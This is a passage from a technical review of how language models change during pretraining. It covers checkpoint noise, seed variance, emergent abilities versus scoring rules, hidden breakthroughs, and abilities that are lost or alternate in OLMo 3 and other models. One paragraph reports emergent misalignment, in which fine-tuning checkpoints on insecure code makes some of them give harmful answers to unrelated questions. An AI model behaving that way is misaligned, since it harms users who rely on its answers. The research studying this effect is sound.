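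The linear argument does not explain why the average score also rose. This probably happened because the weights fluctuate around the bottom of a valley in the loss, and their average lies closer to the bottom than most single checkpoints do.

Averaging across checkpoints can hide sudden changes. Twenty checkpoints of the 13-billion-weight model span about 80 billion tokens. OLMo 3's arithmetic collapsed and recovered in less than 40 billion tokens, as part of the alternation between ways of generalizing that Wen and colleagues reported, so an average over 80 billion could have hidden the drop. Plotting the single checkpoints as well as the average is safer.

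In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) show how much a single checkpoint can mislead. They trained some models for 500 steps on artificial sequences of nested brackets before ordinary pretraining, and compared them with models that had no such warm-up. Earlier researchers had credited these warm-ups with teaching the model something about grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this in 12 comparisons, one for each combination of three model sizes and four text mixtures. Their grammar benchmark, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs, and a model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

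In half of the 12 comparisons, the effect of the warm-up at step 10,000 had the opposite sign from its average effect over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000. For one model with 500 million weights, the warm-up seemed to add 2.93 points at step 10,000, but it lowered the score by an average of 0.28 points over the six checkpoints, and the warmed-up model was ahead at only two of them. On the average of ten other benchmarks, none of the 12 comparisons changed sign.

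BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so the choice of questions adds only about 0.15 points of error to a score. The shifts of a point or more from checkpoint to checkpoint were therefore real changes in the models' preferences, though they had no lasting direction. Most of the movement was in the parts of BLiMP that test meaning, such as the use of quantifiers, where the effect of the warm-up had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across checkpoints, compared with 0.9 for syntax.

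Two of the longer runs had much larger swings. One model with 3 billion weights scored 79.2 on BLiMP after 21 billion tokens, 72.2 after 42 billion and 80.7 after 63 billion. Another fell from 79.5 after 84 billion tokens to 64.4 after 100 billion, while its average on the ten other benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 59.1. A 15-point fall is too large to attribute to the questions. But the second run ended there, so nobody knows whether its score would have recovered as the first model's did.

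### Comparing runs with different seeds

Neighboring checkpoints come from the same run and share whatever that run happened to learn. To test how well they can substitute for extra runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks that were noisy over the final checkpoints of a run also varied most between runs. Noise over the final checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from starting weights, and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. A researcher with a single run can therefore tell which benchmarks to distrust, but would need another run to find out whether a particular ability appears at the same point again.

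van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of the ten PolyPythias seeds using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two models give identical answers and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. On two science benchmarks, kappa between models trained with different seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, perhaps because all the models began with the same wrong answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time, so two runs with nearly the same accuracy can disagree on more than a third of the questions.

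Van der Wal and colleagues also used kappa to measure how well each checkpoint agreed with the last checkpoint of its own run. Kappa leveled off at about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then resumed rising. It has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint, which is compared with itself, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the models were settling down. But a kappa of about 0.5 at step 10,000 does mean that many answers had yet to change.

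Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy dropped in every model size except the largest, and it dropped most in the smallest. The drop appears in the typical run at each of these sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between a small model's narrow internal representations and the much larger vocabulary it has to predict.

The extra seeds also exposed runs that had gone wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the 50 runs, meaning runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were the same two 410-million-weight runs with loss spikes that Kishino and colleagues left out. To investigate, Van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their norm and variance, then used a statistical model to sort the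 checkpoints into five states. Normal runs went through the states in order, but the two outliers left one state too early, later returned to an earlier state, and then lost accuracy sharply. If one of these had been EleutherAI's only run at that size, its drop in accuracy could have been mistaken for a normal part of training.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

The last precaution is to use a continuous score. It comes from a dispute about emergent abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

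Their argument starts from a smooth improvement. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N, so that loss = (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly toward 1. If a task requires K tokens in a row to be right, and errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is

accuracy = p^K

where p is the probability of getting one token right. For an answer of five tokens:

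| Probability of each token being right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, in proportion to the improvement on each token, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets 0.3% of answers right will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about three times in four. Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, because the score on a question changes only when the correct option overtakes the leading wrong one.

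Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to acquire these skills abruptly as size increased when scored on exact answers, but the improvement was smooth when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. With many more test questions, even the small models turned out to be better than chance. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the sudden gains others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities.

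Their argument is about model size, but the formula also works for training steps. If the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.90 to 0.91 between two checkpoints, accuracy on five-token answers rises by 3.4 points. Exact-match scoring can magnify a small change late in training several times, but under the same assumptions it can't turn a tiny change per token into a drop in accuracy from 90% to 10%.

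Exact answers are often what matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. A jump in exact accuracy is therefore a real jump for the person using the model, even if, as Schaeffer and colleagues claim, the model's underlying skill improves smoothly and predictably.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge that claim more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and math word problems, every model stayed at chance until its training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer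 and with the Brier score, and still found the turning point.

These results are good evidence that some abilities start to appear at a point nobody could predict by extrapolating earlier scores. They are weaker evidence for sudden jumps, since scores rose gradually after that point. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on all 12 benchmarks, so there is little reason to expect broad test scores to change while the loss stays the same.

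Continuous scores can mislead too. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score was already improving before the loss reached the threshold, but they warn that this does not always mean progress on the task. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options, where lower is better. If it learns only to give each option 25%, the score improves to 0.75, although its predictions contain no more information about the correct answers. Checking accuracy alongside the continuous score catches this.

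Some sudden changes still look sudden under continuous measurement. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of threshold scores, tracks the internals of small models with continuous measures, and still finds discontinuous changes. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that better metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. In one kind that remains, training runs with different seeds split into some that master a task and others that fail, with few in between.

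Averaging over seeds can hide a split like that, or a sudden gain. If five runs each acquire an ability within 1,000 steps, but at different points in training, their average rises gradually even though no single run does. Plotting each run separately before averaging makes sudden changes easier to find.

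## Finding sudden gains inside a smooth loss curve

Averaging the loss over text can hide a sudden gain, just as averaging over seeds can, because the loss depends on thousands of small skills that a model may learn at different steps. To see a single jump, researchers split the loss into parts by tracking individual tokens, grouping tokens whose losses fall together, or calculating how much of a change in loss came from movement in one direction of weight space.

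### Jumps that show in the loss curve

The best-known jumps are large enough to see without splitting the loss into parts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes one that occurs when a model forms induction heads. Attention heads are units in a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and induction heads are attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If a text contains the word "attention", stored as the tokens "atten" and "tion", then at the next "atten" an induction head copies information from the token that followed the earlier one, making "tion" more probable. These heads form within a short stretch early in training, when the loss curve has a visible bump and the model becomes much better at using information from earlier in its prompt.

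Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a similar event in BERT, a masked language model that fills in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. With all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. They suspected that the model was learning grammar, so they measured how strongly its attention heads linked grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. This score spiked at the start of the drop, then leveled off while the loss kept falling. Accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, jumped soon afterwards.

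To date such events, Chen and colleagues look for the sharpest bend in a curve f. For a chosen interval Δ, the break is the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

A sudden gain can be located at the step where a metric's acceleration peaks, measured as its change over the next Δ steps minus its change over the last Δ. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a specialized attention structure emerged before grammatical ability, which suggested that the structure made the ability possible. They tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss for attention between grammatically related words. When they kept the penalty on throughout training, neither the structure nor the grammatical ability emerged. The penalty also worsened the model's predictions in general, so it may have damaged more than grammar. Models trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000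 steps did better than unmodified ones at step 100,000, though the advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think that early reliance on grammatical attention crowds out another useful strategy.

### Following single tokens

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the loss on each of a million tokens through five training runs of a model with 124 million weights. None of the tokens came from the training text. The mean loss fell smoothly for most of training, but the losses on individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly.

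The five runs used different seeds and shuffled the documents differently, yet the curves for a given token looked alike in all of them. In the median case, a token's smoothed curve in one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Part of this similarity arises simply because an easy token is easy in every run. But the curves also shared peaks and dips, and a peak that appears in runs with different shuffles can't be explained by a particular batch of text. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others, or at least reached a certain state.

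Some sudden changes were increases in loss that later reversed. Chang and colleagues examined 269 tokens that were among the most "forgotten" during training but among the best predicted at the end. For 92% of them, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits, which cuts the token's probability to less than a fifth of its earlier value, and then recovered. Over the last quarter of training, loss fluctuated most on rare tokens and on those that counts of five-word sequences predict poorly.

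It is hard to tell how sudden the changes late in the run were. Chang and colleagues fitted each curve with 25 straight segments, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of steps. Each segment covers roughly a 1.4-fold increase in steps, so the last one spans about 300,000 of the million steps. A jump at step 900,000 would therefore look like a slope, though one at step 2,000 would stand out.

### Splitting the loss by direction

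Even one token can depend on several skills. To predict the tens digit of a sum, a model has to add two digits and also carry a 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more. If it learns these skills at different times, the token's loss combines the effects of both. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method meant to separate such skills, called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). The change in all the weights between two checkpoints can be written as a sum of movements along perpendicular directions, and POLCA estimates how much each movement changed the loss on each token.

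Kangaslahti and colleagues first chose the directions. At regular intervals in training, they used the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, to find the direction of greatest curvature perpendicular to all the ones they already had. For an arithmetic model, they added one direction every 200 steps, 50 in all. They discarded any direction along which the average loss rose over the run, because weights often bounce back and forth along sharply curved directions without the model learning anything.

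The next step assigns the loss changes. For a token x, a direction b and two consecutive checkpoints with weights θ(t) and θ(t+1), the share of the change that belongs to b is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ(t))⟩ × ⟨b, θ(t+1) − θ(t)⟩ + a correction for curvature

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b. If the loss falls by 2 nats per unit of distance and the weights move 0.1 units, movement along b contributes a fall of 0.2 nats. The token's projected loss along b is the sum of these contributions since the start of training. The 50 directions cover a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions, so the projected losses need not add up to the full change in the token's loss.

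Finally, for each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues group tokens whose projected losses have similar shapes, so a token can belong to one group for its digit position and another for its carry. They leave out tokens whose loss rose along that direction, which on average removed 2,361 of 5,000. They then use Chen and colleagues' formula to find when each group's loss curve bends most sharply, and count the bend as a hidden breakthrough if it comes after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

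The arithmetic model had three layers and about 9 million weights, and it learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers over 10,000 training steps. Its loss flattened at about step 1,000. The table compares POLCA with simpler methods by purity, the largest share of carry tokens in any one group.

| Method | Purity of the best carry group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
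| Loss change credited to single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss mostly recovered the digit positions and missed the carries. If the numbers are random, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits involve a carry, so a group with 51% carries is close to chance. The best POLCA group was 97% carries and contained about three quarters of the carry tokens. Random directions did nearly as well at finding carries but found almost no late bends.

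The 36% is the share of groups whose sharpest bend comes after step 1,000, and some of those bends may be slight, because the formula returns a step even for a gently curving line. On a falling curve, the formula as written also picks the end of a drop instead of its start, which would make some dates too late. More importantly, the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Along one direction, the model may suddenly learn to carry, while changes in other directions mask this, so its answers improve gradually. POLCA can show that part of a mechanism formed abruptly, but that doesn't mean the model's behavior changed abruptly.

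Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied the method to English, using a three-layer model of 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They kept 26 of the 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. Projected loss fell abruptly for one group, made up of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the model got better at noun phrases that rename the noun before them and somewhat worse at similar phrases, such as items in a list. These results are less conclusive than the arithmetic ones because the researchers relied partly on their own judgment to label the groups and, unlike with carries, had no known correct labels to check against.

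### Abilities that appear at random steps

POLCA needs checkpoints at most a few hundred steps apart, which public suites rarely offer late in training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used a simpler method that works with Pythia. They tested the five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size, on four single-prompt tasks: repeating a string from earlier in the prompt, finishing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people receives something in a sentence. They counted an ability as present when the model's most probable next token was correct.

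On the string-copying task, all ten runs at 160 and at 410 million weights succeeded by the end of training, while some smaller models never did. Among successful runs, the step at which the ability appeared varied widely by seed but was earlier on average for larger models. The probability of the right token stayed very small, then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. A near tie between two answers can't explain this jump, and neither can the scoring rule, since probability is a continuous measure.

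Baherwani and colleagues used binary search instead of testing all 154 checkpoints of each run. They tested a checkpoint halfway through the run, then one halfway through whichever half had to contain the change, and so on. This assumes that a model never loses an ability once it has it. They say they checked the assumption, and it may well hold for copying. It would fail for something like OLMo 3's easy sums, where accuracy collapsed and came back. Because the search starts from the final checkpoint, a model that gained an ability and lost it before the end would count as never having had it.

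Using a single prompt per task may also make the change look cleaner than it is. The leap came at different training steps for other prompts on the same task. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-weight model, only seven of the ten seeds got all of them right.

To find out what had changed, they compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, which is how much each token draws on each earlier token. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned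 to attend to the previous token and another to the token that should be copied, and the model needed both.

This is good causal evidence that the earlier checkpoint had most of what it needed and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The result is less impressive for copying, because an attention pattern that points to the right token nearly determines the answer. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to test them. The top 16 heads only partly overlapped between copying prompts, with two prompts sharing on average 23% of their combined heads, compared with about 5% for random choices.

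To study why such patterns arrive suddenly, Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they knew the right pattern. In one, a one-layer model read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each depending on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss sat on long plateaus between sudden drops. At the drop they examined closely, two heads had together learned to attend to the three positions that determined one output bit. When the researchers nudged attention toward the right positions from the start, the plateaus vanished. In another task, longer inputs made the plateaus longer, and at the longest length the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps without the nudge. They suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one early, which would explain why larger models gain the abilities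 sooner.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied whether runs ever gain an ability by training hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the model's largest loss on any token of the answer.

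Researchers found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million weights. To imitate separate training runs with less computation, they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and resumed training on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all 80 versions scored close to zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and the others scored 25% or more, and above 20% none stayed near zero. A larger Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded every time at 10%. Guessing scores 25% on these four-option questions, so the skill that split the runs was mainly answering in the required format. Resetting layers also disrupts a model much more than anything in an ordinary run. Still, the experiment shows that training on the same mix of text can leave one copy of a model with a skill and another without it.

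### Phases of training, and errors that last

Another way to find when models change is to look for phases in their overall behavior. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints on about 78,000 words with three simple predictors: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. As in the runs of Chang and colleagues, the models relied first on word frequency and then on longer word sequences. In a third phase, the balance changed slowly. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three predictors together accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

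Michaelov and colleagues found the same sequence in every model they tested, including models with two architectures that are not transformers. They trained some of the models themselves for only 4,000 steps, about 2 billion tokens, and these went through all three phases. The largest changes in how a model predicts ordinary words therefore come early in training. We can't conclude much about rare inputs from this analysis, and the largest Pythia models begin to do well on standard benchmarks only in the last phase, when the simple predictors explain less of their behavior.

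Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found phases in the internal representations of Pythia and OLMo 2. Their main measure, RankMe, is the effective number of directions that a model's representations use:

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the variation that lies along the i-th direction. If the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, RankMe is 100, and if it all lies along one, RankMe is 1. RankMe falls quickly while the learning rate warms up, then grows two- to threefold, then shrinks again, all while the loss falls steadily. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, RankMe rose and fell once more late in pretraining.

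During the expansion, Pythia's predictions matched the counts of word sequences in its training text more and more closely, until the match stopped improving near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, then rose sharply, with most of the gain during the compression. Li and colleagues describe these links as correlations. The sharpness may also depend on the horizontal axis. Du and colleagues plotted TriviaQA scores against training loss and found a smooth, almost perfectly monotonic relationship, though unlike Li and colleagues, they gave the models worked examples.

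The slow compression that Conklin and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 resembles the last of these phases. They report that models with fewer than 7 billion weights struggle to compress late in training, while Li and colleagues found compression even in models with fewer than 1 billion. The two groups measured different quantities, so both could be right. Neither group describes a sudden event late in training.

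If the main structure of a model's behavior settles early, its early mistakes may last. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained an OPT-type model on 100 million words and tracked all 67 categories of BLiMP over 30,800 steps. In 34 categories the model preferred the grammatical sentences both early and late, in nine it switched from the ungrammatical sentences to the grammatical ones, and in none did it switch the other way. In the other 24 it preferred the ungrammatical sentences early and kept doing so, except in one category where it later switched to the grammatical ones.

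Manna and colleagues attribute the model's lasting errors to misleading word pairs. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that relies on word pairs will favor the wrong sentence. They think the model forms such preferences by about step 6,000 and then has trouble losing them. Of the 14 lasting errors that made a fair test, they judged that 12 fit this explanation, but they had not yet built a word-pair model to check it.

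The step 6,000 date is uncertain. Manna and colleagues used two methods to find the step where the preference shifted, and for the nine late switches one method gave an average of about 20,400 and the other about 7,000. Their training run was also short, and GPT-2, which trained on far more text, does better on BLiMP overall, so some of the lasting errors might have disappeared with more training. The result is compatible with the sudden rises and falls that Chang and colleagues saw in single tokens, because the average preference over the 1,000 sentence pairs in a category can keep the same direction while many individual pairs switch.

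### How many of the jumps come late

The studies define a jump differently, but we can still compare when in training the sharp changes occur.

| Study | Length of run | Where the sharp changes fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 million steps, the first 300,000 analyzed | steps 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues, arithmetic | 10,000 steps | after step 1,000 in 36% of groups |
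| Baherwani and colleagues | 143,000 steps | scattered, earlier in larger models |
| Michaelov and colleagues | 4,000 steps in their own models | all three phases within the run |
| Manna and colleagues | 30,800 steps | mostly before step 10,000, with some disputed later ones |

The clearest cases of sudden gains, induction heads and BERT's grammar, come from the steep part of the loss curve. A model's predictions are changing quickly there anyway, as Kishino and colleagues measured in Pythia, so these cases don't show that small changes in predictions can produce a sudden gain.

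The hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found are more relevant here because they come after the loss has flattened. But the models were tiny, and the whole English run covered about 115 million tokens, about as many as Pythia processes in 55 steps. In the amount of text seen, even the end of that run is comparable to the start of a modern one.

Only the experiment by Baherwani and colleagues found sudden gains in behavior throughout a full-length public training run. Some of the smaller Pythia models abruptly learned to copy a string, between one checkpoint and the next, long after the early fall in loss. Larger models gained the same abilities sooner, so the late jumps in this experiment came mostly from small models that were slow to learn something simple. A model with many billions of weights might still acquire harder abilities just as abruptly late in its run, but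 Baherwani and colleagues tested no model above 410 million weights.

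## Testing for abilities that are lost or that come and go

To use binary search on the Pythia checkpoints, Baherwani and colleagues had to assume that a model keeps an ability once it has it. In other experiments, models have lost abilities, and sometimes regained them, while the training loss kept falling. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal lost abilities, so researchers design tests to detect them.

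### Pitting a rule against a habit

On most text, several ways of predicting the next word give the same answer. After "Tom cried because", a model may predict "he" because it has learned that Tom is usually a man's name, or because "he" is more common than "she" in its training text. The prompt "Sue cried because" separates the two explanations, since a model that uses the name should predict "she" while one that relies on word frequency should still predict "he".

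Researchers score both conflict items, like the prompt about Sue, and agreement items, like the prompt about Tom, at every checkpoint. If a model fails only the conflict items, it can still supply a pronoun but has stopped following the rule. If it fails both, it has lost something more basic. Passing the agreement items doesn't show that a model uses the name, however, because a model that always gives "he" the higher probability will pass them all.

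The usual score counts an item as correct if the model gives the rule's answer a higher probability than the habit's answer. A model that favors neither answer gets about half the items right, so a score near zero means the model favors the habit's answer almost every time.

### Alternation in OLMo 3 and Apertus

The most direct evidence on late training comes from Wen and colleagues, who ran six kinds of conflict test on checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). Most of the prompts begin with 4 to 102 worked examples and end with a question on which the habit gives the wrong answer.

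| Test | What the habit does | What the rule requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | uses the familiar labels | use the labels shown in the prompt | praise labeled "negative" in every example |
| Repetitive answer | repeats the previous answer | solve the problem | every example has the answer 83, the new one 16 |
| Successive answer | keeps counting up | solve the problem | answers run 1, 2, 3, then the question is 68 − 60 |
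| Truthy answer | goes by what sounds true | go by what is true | a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there (true) |
| Intuitive answer | gives the first answer that suggests itself | work it out | a bat and ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more, so the ball costs 5 cents |
| Persona questions | treats biographical facts separately | infer whose biography it is | facts about Hitler's alias and dog, then a question about his doctor |

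The largest swing they report is on a successive-answer test. The prompt contains 32 easy sums whose answers count upward, followed by a sum that breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 final sums, so about 400 answers went from right to wrong within 20 billion tokens, and about as many went from wrong to right in the next 20 billion. Sampling error on a score of 81% is less than 2 points.

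Results on the other tests also changed, in ways that depended on the size of the model. On film reviews with flipped labels, the 7-billion-parameter model always stuck to the familiar labels, while the 32-billion-parameter model often followed the prompt. The smaller model also stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test throughout pretraining and kept giving the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question. The larger model began to alternate between the intuitive and correct answers to such trick questions only after a lot of training.

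On the persona questions, the larger OLMo 3 named Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward. Its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. Wen and colleagues sampled each question 200 times, but each persona has only five test questions, so a changed answer to one question could account for a large part of such a swing.

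Checkpoints also varied in how they responded to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues gave many OLMo 3 checkpoints the same fine-tuning on insecure code. Some became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pretraining.

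Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping". Their correlations suggest that a model can switch modes on some tasks without switching on others, although the name implies that the whole model switches. Across checkpoints, accuracy on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels had a correlation of 0.43, while the correlation between reviews and topic labels was below 0.1. A checkpoint that ignores the prompt on one task may therefore follow it on another. The correlations were higher in the larger models. In a first version from May 2026, the researchers described the modes as distinct algorithms run by distinct circuits. In the later paper, they refer to different computations, which is safer because the tests record only the model's answers.

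### What the noise checks rule out

Nishida and colleagues found that ordinary benchmark scores also fluctuate between late checkpoints, so Wen and colleagues had to show that their results were not just this fluctuation. Their first evidence was the smooth scores on the ten common datasets, which cover sentiment labels, math word problems and general knowledge. They also repeated some flipped-label tests on paraphrased reviews. Accuracy on the originals and the paraphrases rose and fell together, which would not happen if the changes came from quirks of particular wordings.

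The results are averages over four random seeds, which change only the worked examples in the prompt. All four use the same training run, so nobody knows whether a second OLMo 3 training run would collapse on the same test at the same point, or at all.

A third check tested whether the optimizer was bouncing between two sides of a valley in the loss. Wen and colleagues took intermediate checkpoints, restored the optimizer's state and trained for one more step on random pretraining text. The answers hardly changed, even with small batches and a learning rate of 0.01, which is very high for such a model. This rules out a flip at every step but not a slower oscillation, because 20 billion tokens take thousands of steps. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints along the oscillating curve reduced the swings without removing them, so only part of the movement may be fluctuation that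 averaging can remove.

The Apertus results are a weaker replication than they look. Apertus has a little over 40 intermediate checkpoints for 15 trillion tokens, or one about every 350 billion tokens, so a collapse as brief as the one in OLMo 3 would usually fall between two of them. Wen and colleagues did find large swings in both Apertus models, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how quickly the swings happened. They also don't set a threshold for how large a swing counts as a hop, so "frequently" is a judgment based on looking at the curves.

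### Competition for capacity, and an attempt at steering

Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is competition for limited capacity. In their account, a model learns shallow habits early, and more general mechanisms have to compete with them for the same weights. The text in each stretch of training may then determine which prevail.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of data order by continuing to train an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight model on three selections of pretraining text. One was random, one had pushed the original run toward counting upward, and one had pushed it toward doing the sums. Accuracy on the successive-answer test kept swinging with the random text but settled in the intended direction with either of the others. They acknowledge that this is a small experiment on one test, but it is the best evidence that the order of the data matters here.

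This is also puzzling, because any two stretches of 20 billion tokens in a shuffled run should be nearly alike. If a document has about 1,000 tokens, each stretch contains 20 million documents. A kind of document that makes up 1% of the mix then appears 200,000 times, give or take about 450, so its share varies by only 0.2% of its value from one stretch to the next. Only kinds as rare as one document in a million vary by a fifth or more. So either very rare documents have a large effect on these tests, or the model is so close to a tie between rule and habit that a slight change decides which one it follows. The steering experiment fits both explanations.

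Wen and colleagues also used their tests to pick the two OLMo 3 checkpoints, at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, that later differed so much in their resistance to attack. The earlier one had done consistently better on the tests, and it was also better at reasoning. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, it scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training.

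The selection was fair, because the tests used to pick the checkpoints were not the tests used to compare them. But one good pick is limited evidence. If Wen and colleagues used the main set of 448 GPQA questions, sampling error alone would typically make two independent scores around 33% differ by about 3 points, roughly half the 6.5-point gap they found. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* gives some support to the idea that the last checkpoint isn't always the best one to build on. It reports that a 1-billion-weight OLMo pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion.

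Internal measurements did not predict which checkpoints would follow the rules. Wen and colleagues tried RankMe on the models' representations and several measures based on gradients. They picked the best layer for each measure, and the average correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. A random measure reached 0.4 when they picked its best layer the same way.

### A pronoun rule that a small model learned and lost

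Alternation doesn't show whether a rule can disappear for good. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) tracked one rule through the whole training of a very small model, which had 11.5 million weights and trained for 4,400 steps on 288 million tokens of web text. Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has memorized its training data, and the paper's title refers to the reverse.

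In one run testing the rule about Sue and Tom, accuracy on conflict items reached 0.94 by step 925 but was near zero by step 3,500, while accuracy on agreement items was still 1.00. The training text did not change between those steps and still contained examples of the rule.

Li and Sreedhar trained nine models on web text, using three amounts of data and three seeds for each. None kept the rule to the end, which they defined as having an accuracy of at least 0.8. All nine of their models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, did. They attribute the difference to support frequency, meaning how often the rule prevails in the training text. "She" follows a girl's name far more often in the stories than in the web text.

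The main pronoun test has only 12 conflict items held out from training, so each item is worth about 8 percentage points. The three models trained on the full web corpus ended with zero, two and two items right. Li and Sreedhar found the same rise and fall on a separate set of 864 items with different sentence patterns. Their classification rule still labels all three runs "unstable", because accuracy was moving by at least 0.2 over the last tenth of the evaluations, which takes a change of only three items on a 12-item test. The models might have recovered with longer training.

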